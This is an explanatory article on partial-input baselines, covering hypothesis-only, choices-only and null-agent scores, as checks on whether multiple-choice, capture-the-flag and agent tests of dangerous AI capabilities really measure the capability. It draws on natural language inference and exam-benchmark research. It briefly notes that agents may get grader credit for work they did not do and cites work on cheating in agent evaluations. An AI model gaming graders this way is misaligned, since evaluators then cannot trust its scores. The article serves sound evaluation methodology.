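# Partial-input baselines as a check on dangerous-capability evaluations

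## What partial-input baselines are and why dangerous-capability tests might need them

A partial-input baseline is the score an AI model gets on a test when the tester withholds a part of each item that the model should need. For example, a model that sees the four answer options of an exam question but not the question should do no better than chance. If it does much better, the options contain clues to the answer, and the model's score on the complete exam may partly reflect those clues rather than the ability the exam is meant to measure. Researchers in language processing have relied on this check since 2018, when they found that models could correctly label many items in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs, after reading only one sentence of each pair.

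The same doubt can arise about dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether an AI system can do something that would enable serious harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by AI scientists from several countries, lists cyberattack, manipulation, deception, AI research, unconstrained autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge as the capabilities to look for. In practice, biology, cyber and autonomy get most of the attention.

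### Who runs the tests and what hangs on them

Developers test their own models, usually before release. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed what eight AI companies had published about their biology tests. Anthropic reported ten such tests for its model Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini, while Ho and Berg found nothing from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Partial-input baselines are easy to run on closed questions with automatic grading, which made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

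A developer has some incentive to test its own product gently, so outside testers matter too. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, a government body founded in November 2023, examines frontier models before deployment. But it has no legal power to compel access and depends on the companies' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The institute's American counterpart is a unit of NIST, the federal standards agency. The unit was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until 2026, and much of its published work still carries that name. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the new name, the unit makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattack and biological or chemical weapons.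 Outside testers also include specialist organisations such as SecureBio, which writes and runs biology tests, and METR, which measures what AI agents can do on their own.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, write that highly consequential release decisions by companies and governments "partially rely" on evaluations. The usual mechanism is an if-then commitment, in which a developer promises in advance to have certain safeguards in place if a model reaches some level of capability. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its policy had a tier, AI Safety Level 3, for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic's tests did not show that Claude Opus 4 had met that threshold, but the company could not rule it out, so it applied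 the stricter protections as a precaution.

A score can also trigger safeguards directly. Bengio and colleagues report that xAI's framework sets its thresholds by scores on public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities. Anything that changes such a score without changing the capability can mislead decision-makers into needless caution or false comfort, depending on how they use the score.

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a system's capabilities but not upper bounds. A failed test may only mean that the testers did not get the best out of the model, whereas a completed task "conclusively establishes the presence of those capabilities." But a completed task establishes the capability it is meant to test only if the system could not have completed the task without that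 capability. Barnett and Thiergart themselves say that evaluations assume the measured tasks are good proxies for real ones, and a partial-input baseline tests one part of that assumption.

Ho and Berg find a similar asymmetry in biology. They think a poor score on the published biology benchmarks is a good sign that a model adds little risk, but a good score is highly ambiguous. Much of this ambiguity is unrelated to partial inputs. For instance, no written test, however carefully written, shows whether a person could do the work in a laboratory. Uplift studies, which compare people attempting a task with and without AI help, provide stronger evidence on that point. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* estimates that a well-powered uplift study costs millions of dollars, compared with tens to hundreds of thousands for developing a benchmark. Rerunning an existing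 benchmark with part of each item missing costs even less, so the check is worth considering even though it addresses only a small part of the problem.

### Three formats

*Multiple choice* is the simplest format. The model reads a question, sometimes with a figure or laboratory protocol attached, and picks an answer from a list. WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, uses this format.

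In a *capture-the-flag* task, the model must break into a computer system or defeat some other security measure to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called the flag. These tasks began as competition puzzles for human hackers. The grader usually checks only the flag.

A *long agent task* gives the model a goal, a set of tools and many steps in which to use them. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, describe agent evaluations generally as tests of whether a model can use tools in a feedback loop to solve complex problems. This description also covers capture-the-flag tasks, but the long tasks in autonomy testing are more like jobs, such as repairing software or running a machine-learning experiment. A script or a second model then grades the result.

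The formats differ in what a model could exploit. In multiple choice, the right answer is listed, and the model only has to tell it apart from the other options. In a capture-the-flag task, the model has to find the flag, and there may be more than one way to reach it. In a long agent task, the model has to satisfy the grader, and a careless grader may give credit for work the model didn't do.

### Baselines, chance and artifacts

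*Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes the original method. Researchers choose which part of the input to keep, cut every training and test example down to that part, train a new model from scratch on the reduced training set, and score it on the reduced test set. If the model does well, the dataset contains artifacts, which are regularities left over from how people made or graded the test that let a model pass an item without the skill being tested. Reading the items one at a time will not reliably reveal artifacts, because many are visible only in aggregate. For example, a correct option that is slightly longer than the others looks normal in any single question, but a model can exploit the pattern if it recurs across the test.

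The variants take their names from what the model still sees:

- A *hypothesis-only baseline* belongs to inference tasks, where the model must say whether one sentence follows from another. It sees the second sentence and not the first.
- A *question-only baseline* keeps the question and drops the image, passage, protocol or data that the question is about.
- A *choices-only baseline* keeps the answer options and drops the question.

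An agent task may have no single passage to delete, so the closest equivalent is a *null agent*, which takes no action or submits nothing. Its score is the credit an agent can get without doing the task. All of these baselines are forms of *ablation*, which means rerunning a test with one component removed and everything else unchanged.

Each score should appear beside its *chance level*, the score that random answering would earn under the test's format and scoring rule. With four options and one right answer, chance is 25%, and with ten options it is 10%. If the model must mark each of five statements true or false and gets credit only for a perfect set, chance is one in 32, about 3%. In a capture-the-flag task, where the model must submit a secret string (the flag), chance is effectively zero unless the string is very short.

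Testers of current language models often skip the training step and prompt an existing model with the reduced item. This is quicker, but it can miss much of the leak. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, gave the small model Qwen3-4B only the options from MMLU-Pro, a general exam benchmark where chance is 10%. When prompted, the model scored 23%. After training on options alone, it scored 41%, although the leak in the test was the same size both times.

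### The partial-input share

A choices-only score of 45% sounds bad, but how bad depends on chance and on what the model scores with everything in view. One way to put the three numbers together is the partial-input share:

partial-input share = (partial-input score − chance) / (full-input score − chance)

On a hypothetical four-option test, where random guessing would score 25%, a model scores 60% with the full input and 45% with part of it. The share of its above-chance score that it keeps with the partial input is (45 − 25) / (60 − 25) = 20/35, or about 57%.

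The subtraction corrects for lucky guesses. A test-taker who knows some answers and guesses blindly at the rest must know about 47 of 100 items to score 60%, with about 13 more correct by luck. To score 45%, they must know about 27 and guess about 18 correctly. Those 27 known answers are about 57% of the 47. So the share compares how far the model gets beyond guessing when it sees part of the input with how far it gets when it sees all of it.

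It is tempting to conclude that 57% of the model's successes on this test were unearned. This does not follow.

The share compares two average scores and does not track individual items. If the model gets 60 of 100 items right with the full input and 45 right with part of it, anywhere from five to 45 items could be right both times. Even on those items, the model may have reached the answer in different ways. Chandak and colleagues note that a model need not use a shortcut when it can see both the question and the options, just as a student who could have guessed the answer from the options may still have done the calculation.

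The partial-input score may also reflect real skill. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, gives an example where the options are a soda can, styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model might use a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might notice that the other three do not degrade, infer that the missing question was probably about recycling, and answer that. The toolkit therefore has models reconstruct the missing question, and it flags a shortcut only when they choose the right option but their reconstruction does not match the original. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) concludes more generally that choices-only accuracy is not enough to show that a model or a dataset is at fault. This matters for hazardous subjects because anyone who can reconstruct a virology experiment from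 four answer options knows some virology.

A null agent, by contrast, does nothing, so its points cannot reflect any skill. But this does not show that a working agent earned its points on the same tasks by doing nothing.

The share can also understate the problem. Feng and colleagues stress that a partial-input baseline can fail on a dataset full of artifacts, because some patterns show up only when all the parts are present. A low share therefore shows only that this model found little to exploit in this part of the input.

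The share also depends on how well the model does with the full input. If a later model scores 95% on the invented test with the full input and still 45% with part of it, the share drops to 20/70, about 29%, though the items are exactly as leaky as before. Near chance, the share becomes unstable. A model that scores 30% with the full input and 28% with the partial one has a share of 60%, but on a test of 100 items, three points above chance is well within the noise. Reports should therefore always give both scores alongside the share. A high share is a warning to inspect the items and the model's working before basing a decision on the full-input score.

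### Withholding needed input and changing the format

Everything above depends on withholding something the capability should need. Nobody can answer a question they have not read, interpret a gel they have not seen, or break into a machine that is not there, so scores on a sound test should fall to chance when these things are withheld.

A competent virologist should not need four answer options to say what went wrong with an experiment. Removing the options and asking the model to answer in its own words changes the test's format and makes it harder, because the model must produce the answer instead of just recognising it. Chandak and colleagues show DeepSeek v3 picking the correct option on an MMLU-Pro question, then answering the same question wrongly without the options. They favour the free-answer format for general use, with another model checking the answer against a reference.

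A high score on a multiple-choice test without the questions casts doubt on the test, while a high score without the options is good evidence that the model knows the material. The two methods are easy to confuse because both delete part of each item. A low score without the options is harder to interpret, because the model may have lost either a shortcut or legitimate help, such as options that clarify a vague question. Chandak and colleagues therefore restrict their method to questions specific enough to have one identifiable answer. The formula for the partial-input share should exclude free-answer scores, as well as the scores of agents denied a tool that a real attacker would have.

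Evaluators can check any deletion by asking whether a person with the capability could still do the task. After the deletions in this table, that person should not be able to do it.

| Format | Part to withhold | Score a sound test should then give |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text only | The question, leaving the options | Chance: 25% with four options |
| Multiple choice about an image, passage, protocol or data | That material, leaving the question and options | Chance |
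| Capture-the-flag task | The target machine or files, leaving the task description | Zero |
| Long agent task | The files or data the work depends on | Zero, or whatever credit the remaining work deserves |
| Long agent task, null agent | All action by the agent | Zero |

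## Inference sentences judged without their premise

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the hypothesis, follows from another, the premise. A model picks one of three labels: *entailment* if the premise makes the hypothesis true, *contradiction* if the premise makes it false, and *neutral* if the premise does neither. Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, illustrated the task with the hypothesis "Two children are swimming in the pool." The label is entailment if the premise says that two boys are swimming in the pool, contradiction if it says that two women are swimming there, and neutral if it says that two girls are playing basketball. The hypothesis is the same each time, so a model that never sees the premise should have no way to choose the label.

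In 2018, three research groups found that models could choose quite well without it. The explanation lies in how people had written the sentences.

### How crowdworkers wrote the sentences

*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, because existing collections were too small for training neural networks. SNLI has 570,152 sentence pairs, about a hundred times as many as any earlier collection of its kind. Nearly all the premises are captions from Flickr30k, a set of plain descriptions of photographs.

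The hypotheses came from about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker read a photo's caption, without seeing the photo, and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. The instructions gave examples for the caption "Two dogs are running through a field": there are animals outdoors (true), some puppies are running to catch a stick (possibly true), and the pets are sitting on a couch (false). Since workers wrote one hypothesis of each kind, the three labels are almost equally common, and random guessing scores about 33%.

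Bowman and colleagues checked the labels by showing about a tenth of the pairs to four more workers each. For 98% of those pairs, at least three of the five people involved agreed on the label. This is good evidence that the labels are right, but no evidence that anyone needs the premise to find them, because the checkers always saw both sentences. Any review in which experts read complete items likewise fails to test whether part of an item is enough to answer it.

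### The hypothesis-only studies of 2018

All three groups cut the items down to the hypothesis and trained a new model on what was left, the method that Feng and colleagues later set out step by step. They differed mainly in the model. Tsuchiya used Naive Bayes, one of the simplest text classifiers. For a hypothesis with the words x₁ to xₙ, it picks the label y with the highest value of

P(y) × P(x₁|y) × P(x₂|y) × … × P(xₙ|y)

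P(y) is how common the label y is in the training data, and P(xᵢ|y) is how often the word xᵢ appears in hypotheses with that label. Word order does not affect the result. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that also counts pairs of neighbouring words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) modified InferSent, a neural network that processes words in sequence, to take only the hypothesis as input.

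| Work | Model | Hypothesis-only accuracy on SNLI | Majority-class baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsuchiya | Naive Bayes | 63.3% | 34.3% |
| Gururangan and colleagues | fastText | 67.0% | 34.3% |
| Poliak and colleagues | InferSent | 69.0% | 34.3% |

The majority-class baseline is the score for giving every item the most common label. It is slightly above a third because the labels in the test set are not perfectly balanced. Even Naive Bayes scored nearly twice that. The best model in Bowman and colleagues' original paper scored 78.2% with both sentences, and InferSent came within ten points of that without the premises.

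Other datasets besides SNLI were leaky too. On MultiNLI, a successor that added fiction, letters and telephone speech, fastText scored 53.9% against a majority baseline of 35.4%. Poliak and colleagues tried ten datasets, and their model beat the majority baseline on six. On the other four, it gave every item the most common label.

Tsuchiya suspected that free writing by crowdworkers had caused the leak in SNLI. SICK, an older inference dataset, also describes everyday scenes and draws on the same photo captions, but its makers derived the sentences from the originals by hand-written rules. On SICK, Naive Bayes scored 56.7%, exactly the majority baseline. Poliak and colleagues' wider survey fits this explanation only partly. Their largest relative gains came on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people wrote the hypotheses, but they also found a leak in SPR, a dataset generated from templates. There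 the hypothesis-only model scored 86.6%, 21 points above the majority baseline and six points above the best published result for models that read both sentences.

### What gave the labels away

Gururangan and colleagues print one SNLI premise with its three hypotheses, and the clues are visible once one knows to look for them. The premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." Here are the hypotheses without it:

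- "There are at least three people on a loading dock."
- "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family."
- "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks."

The labels, in order, are entailment, neutral and contradiction. A worker can write a sentence that is certainly true by making the premise vaguer, so a woman and two men become "at least three people". An easy way to write one that may or may not be true is to add a motive that the caption doesn't mention, such as the woman providing for her family. The quickest way to write a false one is to add "not". All three sentences are acceptable hypotheses with correct labels, but thousands of workers used the same methods, so a classifier trained on enough hypotheses can learn these patterns and predict the label without the premise.

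Poliak and colleagues measured how much single words give away. For a word w and a label l, they computed

p(l|w) = count(w, l) / count(w)

which is the fraction of the word's appearances that carry that label. If a word told the model nothing, this would be about a third for each label. "Nobody" appeared 52 times in the sentences they counted, every time in a contradiction. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions, because a person who is asleep cannot be doing whatever the photo shows. "Cat" pointed the same way in 84% of cases. Gururangan and colleagues think that this is because the original photos include so many dogs.

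They also found that a hypothesis's length was a clue to its label. Half of all hypotheses with twelve or more tokens (words and punctuation marks) were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments. Some of the patterns may come from the sample answers in the instructions that Bowman and colleagues gave their workers. The sample true caption included the words "animals" and "outdoors", and both became markers of entailment. The sample neutral caption included a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and purpose clauses became a marker of neutral hypotheses.

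Individually, even the most telling words were not very frequent. The classifiers did well by adding up many weak clues.

Some hypothesis-only success came from word meaning rather than quirks of the data. Many of the SPR items ask whether something in a sentence was sentient. Without seeing the original sentences, the model correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient." Those answers depend on what experts and campaigns are, so Poliak and colleagues put them in a separate category. Their baseline could not distinguish the two categories, so they had to read the items to do so.

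Inference was not the first task with this problem. Poliak and colleagues took their idea from work on a story-completion test, on which Roy Schwartz and colleagues had reached state-of-the-art accuracy in 2017 using only the writing style of the two possible endings. Researchers also knew by then that models could answer many questions about images without seeing the images. In fact verification, where a model judges a claim against evidence, models that saw only the claim were competitive with models that also saw the evidence, according to the review of earlier work in *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026).

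### Why a low score does not clear a dataset

Feng and colleagues built two datasets to show why it is a mistake to treat the failure of a partial-input baseline as a sign that a dataset is sound. Some researchers were doing this by 2019.

One artificial dataset contains three copies of every SNLI item, each with the same hypothesis but a different label. The name of the label replaces the premise. For example, "Animals are outdoors" appears once with the premise "Entailment", once with "Neutral" and once with "Contradiction". A hypothesis-only model gets the same input with three different labels, so it cannot beat chance. A model given both sentences can score 100% by reading the label from the premise. The dataset therefore passes the hypothesis-only check even though it is useless as a test of inference.

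A premise-only baseline would catch this at once. Feng and colleagues therefore split the answer between the two sentences. They put one code word (A, C or E) in the premise and another (B, D or F) in the hypothesis, and the pair determines the label:

| | B in the hypothesis | D in the hypothesis | F in the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in the premise** | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
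| **C in the premise** | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| **E in the premise** | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so the B in the hypothesis or the A in the premise alone leaves all three labels possible, but the two together determine the label. If the dataset consisted of just these nine combinations, a hypothesis-only or premise-only model could do no better than chance, while a model given both code words would get everything right without understanding anything. Testing each part separately would never reveal this problem.

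Nobody would build a real test like this, so Feng and colleagues also looked for such patterns in SNLI itself. They used BERT, a stronger language model than those of the 2018 studies. It scored 70.10% with the hypothesis alone and 88.28% with both sentences. A version trained on the hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise scored 74.6%. That gain of 4.5 points means that a model given one extra noun could solve 15% of the items classed as hard because the hypothesis-only model failed on them.

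One of these items has the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and a premise that ends in the word "camera". The hypothesis-only model wrongly chose entailment, and the model with the extra noun correctly chose contradiction. Among the training items that the second model represented most similarly, Feng and colleagues found others about crying children with premises ending in "camera". All of them were contradictions, presumably because people in photographs tend to smile at cameras.

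Feng and colleagues call the last noun an artifact because it looks useless to a human, which seems a little strong. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis is that a boy is playing with toys. A person might reasonably guess from "train" that toys are involved, so some of the 15% may be sensible guesses from a fragment of the premise. But the models plainly used a pattern across the two sentences that the hypothesis-only baseline could not have detected, which is enough for their argument.

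McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models were relying on a simpler pattern, answering "entailment" whenever all the words of the hypothesis also appeared in the premise. In the MultiNLI training set, they counted 2,158 items where this rule gives the right answer and 261 where it gives the wrong one. The rule is still invalid, since "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not entail "The doctor paid the actor." They wrote a new test set, HANS, in which the rule or a narrower version of it gives the wrong answer on half the items. Four models that scored well on MultiNLI, including BERT, mostly got less than 10% of those items right, where chance was 50%. When the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object, BERT scored 0%. A baseline given only one of the two sentences cannot detect this pattern, because word overlap is a relation between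 them.

Filtering out the leaky items does not solve this. Gururangan and colleagues released the SNLI test items that their fastText model got wrong as a "hard" subset, and warned that these might have artifacts of their own. In *Don't Learn, Ground*, Ignatev, Santeer and colleagues (2025) later tested a crude method that ranks hypotheses by how many words and phrases they share with the premise. They ran it on about 280 items from the hard subset and about 280 of the remaining, "easy" items. It scored 39.1% on the easy items and 44.6% on the hard ones. The difference is small for samples of this size, but it suggests that removing items with clues in the hypothesis left, or even strengthened, a clue in the overlap with the premise.

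SICK is also a reason to be cautious about a clean result. It passed the hypothesis-only check in tests by Tsuchiya and by Poliak and colleagues, but as Gururangan and colleagues point out, Alice Lai and Julia Hockenmaier had shown in 2014 that negation, word overlap and similar features were highly predictive of its labels. Part of the reason it passed may be that 56.7% of its test items are neutral. Tsuchiya's classifier answered "neutral" to 4,919 of the 4,927 items, and a weak clue to one of the rarer labels would hardly have affected its accuracy.

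### Why a high score does not convict a model

Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the field had overestimated its models. Their main evidence came from retraining three leading models on complete SNLI pairs and scoring them separately on the easy and hard items. The best model, DIIN, got 93.4% of the easy items right and 72.7% of the hard ones, and the other two showed similar drops. The researchers inferred that the models relied heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis.

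The same numbers also support a kinder reading. The hard items are by definition the ones where fastText's clues led to the wrong label. A model that had learned only those clues would have scored close to zero on them, and DIIN scored 72.7%, so it must have used something else, most likely the premise. The hard items may also just be harder. When Ignatev and colleagues ran the later model GPT-4o on their two samples, it fell from 96.3% to 85.6%, although nobody had trained it specifically for SNLI. (It may have met SNLI in its general training data, so this is only suggestive.)

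Tsuchiya gathered more direct evidence by testing two neural networks, trained on complete pairs, with every word of the premises replaced by a blank symbol. One of them still scored 66.0% on the easy items, about twice chance. This shows that the network had learned to use clues in the hypothesis and could fall back on them, but not what it did when the premise was present.

*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (Srikanth and Rudinger, 2022) tests whether a full-input model uses the premise. The model was RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. On SNLI it scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences, a partial-input share of about 64%. Srikanth and Rudinger kept the hypothesis of a test item and rewrote its premise so that the correct label changed. A model that uses only the hypothesis must give the same answer to both versions. For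 example, one SNLI hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise puts her in a lush green field, so the label is contradiction. The edited premise puts her on an ox in the middle of the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment.

The researchers wanted items on which a model would be likely to ignore the premise, so they edited only items that were easy for a hypothesis-only RoBERTa or for a simple word-counting model that saw both sentences. They edited 300 SNLI items, 50 for each of the six possible changes of label, and 300 items from a related task. In that task, the model reads a premise, a hypothesis and a further sentence, and predicts whether the further sentence makes the hypothesis more or less likely. One author edited the items, and the other labelled them without seeing the intended answers. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and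 1 is perfect, was 0.78 for SNLI and 0.76 for the related task.

RoBERTa, with no further training, got about 73% of the edited SNLI items right on average, and about 75% of the others. It did best when an edit turned a contradiction into an entailment (90%), and scored between 76% and 78% in four of the other five directions. To check whether the edits had introduced obvious new giveaway words, Srikanth and Rudinger ran the word-counting model on the same items. It scored 16% on SNLI and 24.3% on the related task, well below chance, so the words still mostly pointed to the old answers and RoBERTa was overriding those cues.

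When an edit turned a neutral item into an entailment, RoBERTa scored only 42%, often sticking with "neutral". Srikanth and Rudinger overlook this case when they say that accuracy was consistently above 70%. RoBERTa's 73% on the edited items is also well below the 91% it scored on the ordinary test. Some of the gap may come from the edited sentences being unusual, but some probably comes from the model still relying on the old clues.

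They conclude that partial-input baselines are "agnostic warning signs". A high score shows that a model could be ignoring the rest of the input. Testing whether it does requires changing the rest of the input and checking whether the answers change. This fits McCoy and colleagues' results better than it might seem. RoBERTa could often override clues in the hypothesis, while BERT could hardly ever override word overlap. How much a model relies on a shortcut depends on both the model and the shortcut, and a baseline score doesn't measure that reliance.

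### From trained baselines to prompted models

It was easy to train a baseline on SNLI because a classifier could learn the workers' habits from its roughly 550,000 training pairs. Many current tests are too small for that, and testers now mostly prompt an already trained model instead.

McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, adapted the hypothesis-only idea to prompting. They prompted three large language models, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, to label each hypothesis true, false or unknown, without its premise and without training on the dataset. They also tested the models on the same hypotheses paired with altered premises, in which a random verb phrase replaced the original, so that "entailment" was almost always the wrong answer. The models were still about twice as likely to answer "entailment" when they had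 labelled the hypothesis true on its own. For example, a model that labels "George Bush is a politician from Texas" true tends to label it as entailed by whatever premise about him it is given.

The classifiers in the 2018 studies had learned how SNLI's workers wrote, whereas the prompted models took a different shortcut, using knowledge of the world from their training. A prompted baseline is good at finding answers that a model can give from such knowledge. It is much worse at finding patterns peculiar to one test, because the model hasn't seen enough of the test to learn them.

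In Tsuchiya's experiments on SNLI, a Naive Bayes classifier trained on hypotheses alone scored 63.3%. Two neural networks trained with premises did much better on the full task, but they scored 54.1% and 48.6% when Tsuchiya blanked out the premises at test time. They had learned to use the premise, and their training had not required them to extract all the information they could from the hypothesis.

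The text that replaces the premise also affects the score. Ignatev and colleagues replaced the premises with the sentence "Something is happening." A RoBERTa model trained on complete pairs then scored 51.4% on the easy items and 28.1% on the hard ones. But given only that premise, almost any hypothesis about a man or a dog is neutral. A perfect reasoner would therefore answer "neutral" nearly every time and score about a third, however much the hypotheses revealed about the labels. A tester who uses a filler like this should tell the model that part of the item is missing and ask for its best guess.

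Language models now write test items too, which makes the problem worse. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave three language models the instructions that SNLI's workers had received and had each write a new version of part of the corpus. A BERT model that saw only the hypotheses scored between 86% and 96% on these versions, compared with 72% on the human one. GPT-4 often contradicted a caption by putting people in the water, and the phrase "swimming in a pool" appears more than 10,000 times in the training set of its version, which has 133,629 pairs. A hypothesis-only model trained on the human SNLI did better on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on the human ones. Yet GPT-4's items would have passed an ordinary quality check. Proebsting and Poliak reviewed 300 of them by hand and agreed with 94.3% of the labels, slightly more than for the human-written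 sentences.

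## General exam questions answered from the options alone

Running a choices-only baseline on a prompted model only requires deleting the question. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, did this with four openly available models and three popular tests. ARC covers school science, MMLU covers 57 subjects up to professional level, and in HellaSwag the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Each prompt included five to 25 solved examples, also without their questions.

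The models beat the majority baseline in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test. LLaMA-2 70B had the widest margin, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, about 33 points above the baseline. People wrote HellaSwag's correct answers and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so LLaMA-2 70B may have identified the correct answers by their style.

Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations for how models choose the right answer from the options alone. The first was that the models had memorised the tests. The researchers showed each question with four copies of the right answer, with four blanks, or with no options, and asked for the correct letter. Only a model that remembered the item could know the letter. The models beat the baseline in just one case, by a small margin. The second explanation was that options looked right or wrong on their own. But on ARC and MMLU the models did worse when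 they judged the options one at a time, so they were probably comparing the options with each other.

The third explanation was that the models could work out the missing question from the options. When the researchers had each model write a question to fit the options and then answer it, the scores on ARC and MMLU were close to the choices-only scores. The researchers also read 43 ARC cases where LLaMA-2 had written an answerable question and picked the right option. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the real one.

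### What models do with four bare options

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, by Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, followed this up by testing 12 newer models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. The researchers drew 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test in 285 subjects. The models answered with the complete item and with the options alone, both immediately and after writing out their reasoning. Every model scored well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC.

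Reasoning raised choices-only accuracy in only 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test, compared with at least 25 of 36 on complete items. When GPT-5 Mini reasoned for longer, its choices-only score rose only slightly. On SuperGPQA, a few models that answered immediately did about as well without the question as with it, so their partial-input share was close to 100%. Reasoning widened the gap between the two scores, so a tester who ran those models only without reasoning would have underestimated how well they could do with the question.

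To see how the models were choosing, one researcher sorted 180 reasoning traces (the text a model writes before it answers) from three models on ARC. A second researcher labelled 20 of them independently, and the two agreed 93% of the time. They found five strategies:

| Strategy | What the model does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Picks an option it knows to be true | Living things need energy to survive |
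| Eliminating | Rejects options it knows to be false | Rabbits do not eat mice |
| Spotting patterns | Notes what the options have in common | Three of the four are non-renewable resources |
| Inferring the question | Guesses what the question asked and answers that | It must be about getting reliable results |
| Shallow cues | Uses a feature unrelated to the subject | 1.5 is the "messiest" number |

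Shallow cues appeared less often than the other strategies combined, and they did not work very well. On ARC, relying on them was the only strategy with a clear statistical link to wrong answers. On MMLU, no strategy clearly predicted success or failure.

The researchers compared the questions that models had inferred with the real ones. The inferred question matched the original 83% of the time on ARC and 77% on MMLU when the model had chosen the right option, but only 9% and 13% when it had chosen a wrong one. Some of this gap is almost inevitable, because a model that works out a school-science question will usually answer it correctly. But the 83% and 77% are still much higher than the 42% for LLaMA-2, even allowing for differences in method.

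### An odd one out, and its repair

One ARC item begins "An exothermic reaction could best be demonstrated with a" and offers these options:

- car engine
- refrigerator
- frying pan
- glass bottle

An exothermic reaction gives off heat, as burning fuel does, so the answer is the car engine. Gemini 2.5 Pro got this right without seeing the question. Its trace shows that it used no chemistry and instead sorted the options by kind of object, then picked the car engine because the other three belong in a kitchen.

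Balepur, Desai and Rudinger replaced "car engine" with "gas stove". The right answer is still the option that burns fuel, and a student needs the same knowledge to find it, but the answer is now a kitchen item too. Given only the new options, Gemini chose the glass bottle as the outlier and got the item wrong.

The repair follows an old rule of exam writing that all the options should be the same kind of thing. It is not quite complete, because the model still found an odd one out, which was now a wrong answer. One such decoy is harmless, but if every item had one, models would score below chance without the question, and anyone who noticed the pattern could improve their score by avoiding the odd one out. In a sound set of items, models that see only the options should score at chance, not as low as possible.

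### Artifact or knowledge?

Another item from the same study has the options oil, coal, trees and aluminum. As with the car engine, the model looked for an odd one out. It considered aluminum, the only metal, and trees, the only renewable resource, and chose trees because it judged that a school exam was more likely to ask about renewable resources. This is partly a guess about exam writers, but choosing trees also required knowing which resources are renewable, which is probably what the item was meant to test.

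Some cues to the right answer require no knowledge of the subject. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, measured one by retrieving Wikipedia passages similar to an item's options and finding which option most of the passages resembled. Always choosing that option, without seeing the question, scored up to 9.0% above guessing. For example, Paris gets far more coverage than Tallinn or Antananarivo, so a question with these options is easy to guess if the answer is Paris.

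Answering some other questions from the options alone requires expert knowledge. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested models on 11,990 questions from Ukraine's exam for appeal-court judges. One is about what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one of the wrong options is "various everyday transactions". The Civil Code uses the first phrase, while the second is not legal language, so someone who knows the code could spot the answer without reading the question.

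Such a person seems to know some law, but they have shown only that they can recognise a real legal rule, not that they can find the rule that answers a question. A high choices-only score could therefore come from a model with none of the tested capability, some of it, or enough to reconstruct the question and answer it properly.

### How far to trust the reasoning traces

A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer, so Balepur, Desai and Rudinger checked in three ways whether traces could be trusted to tell these cases apart. Models mostly kept the same answer when they switched from answering immediately to reasoning first. More than 90% of the time, GPT-5 could identify from a trace which option the model had picked. The researchers also altered 42 items that the models had answered correctly, for example by duplicating the right answer or by putting "banana" among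 three scientific aims. The models always either changed their answer or mentioned the oddity.

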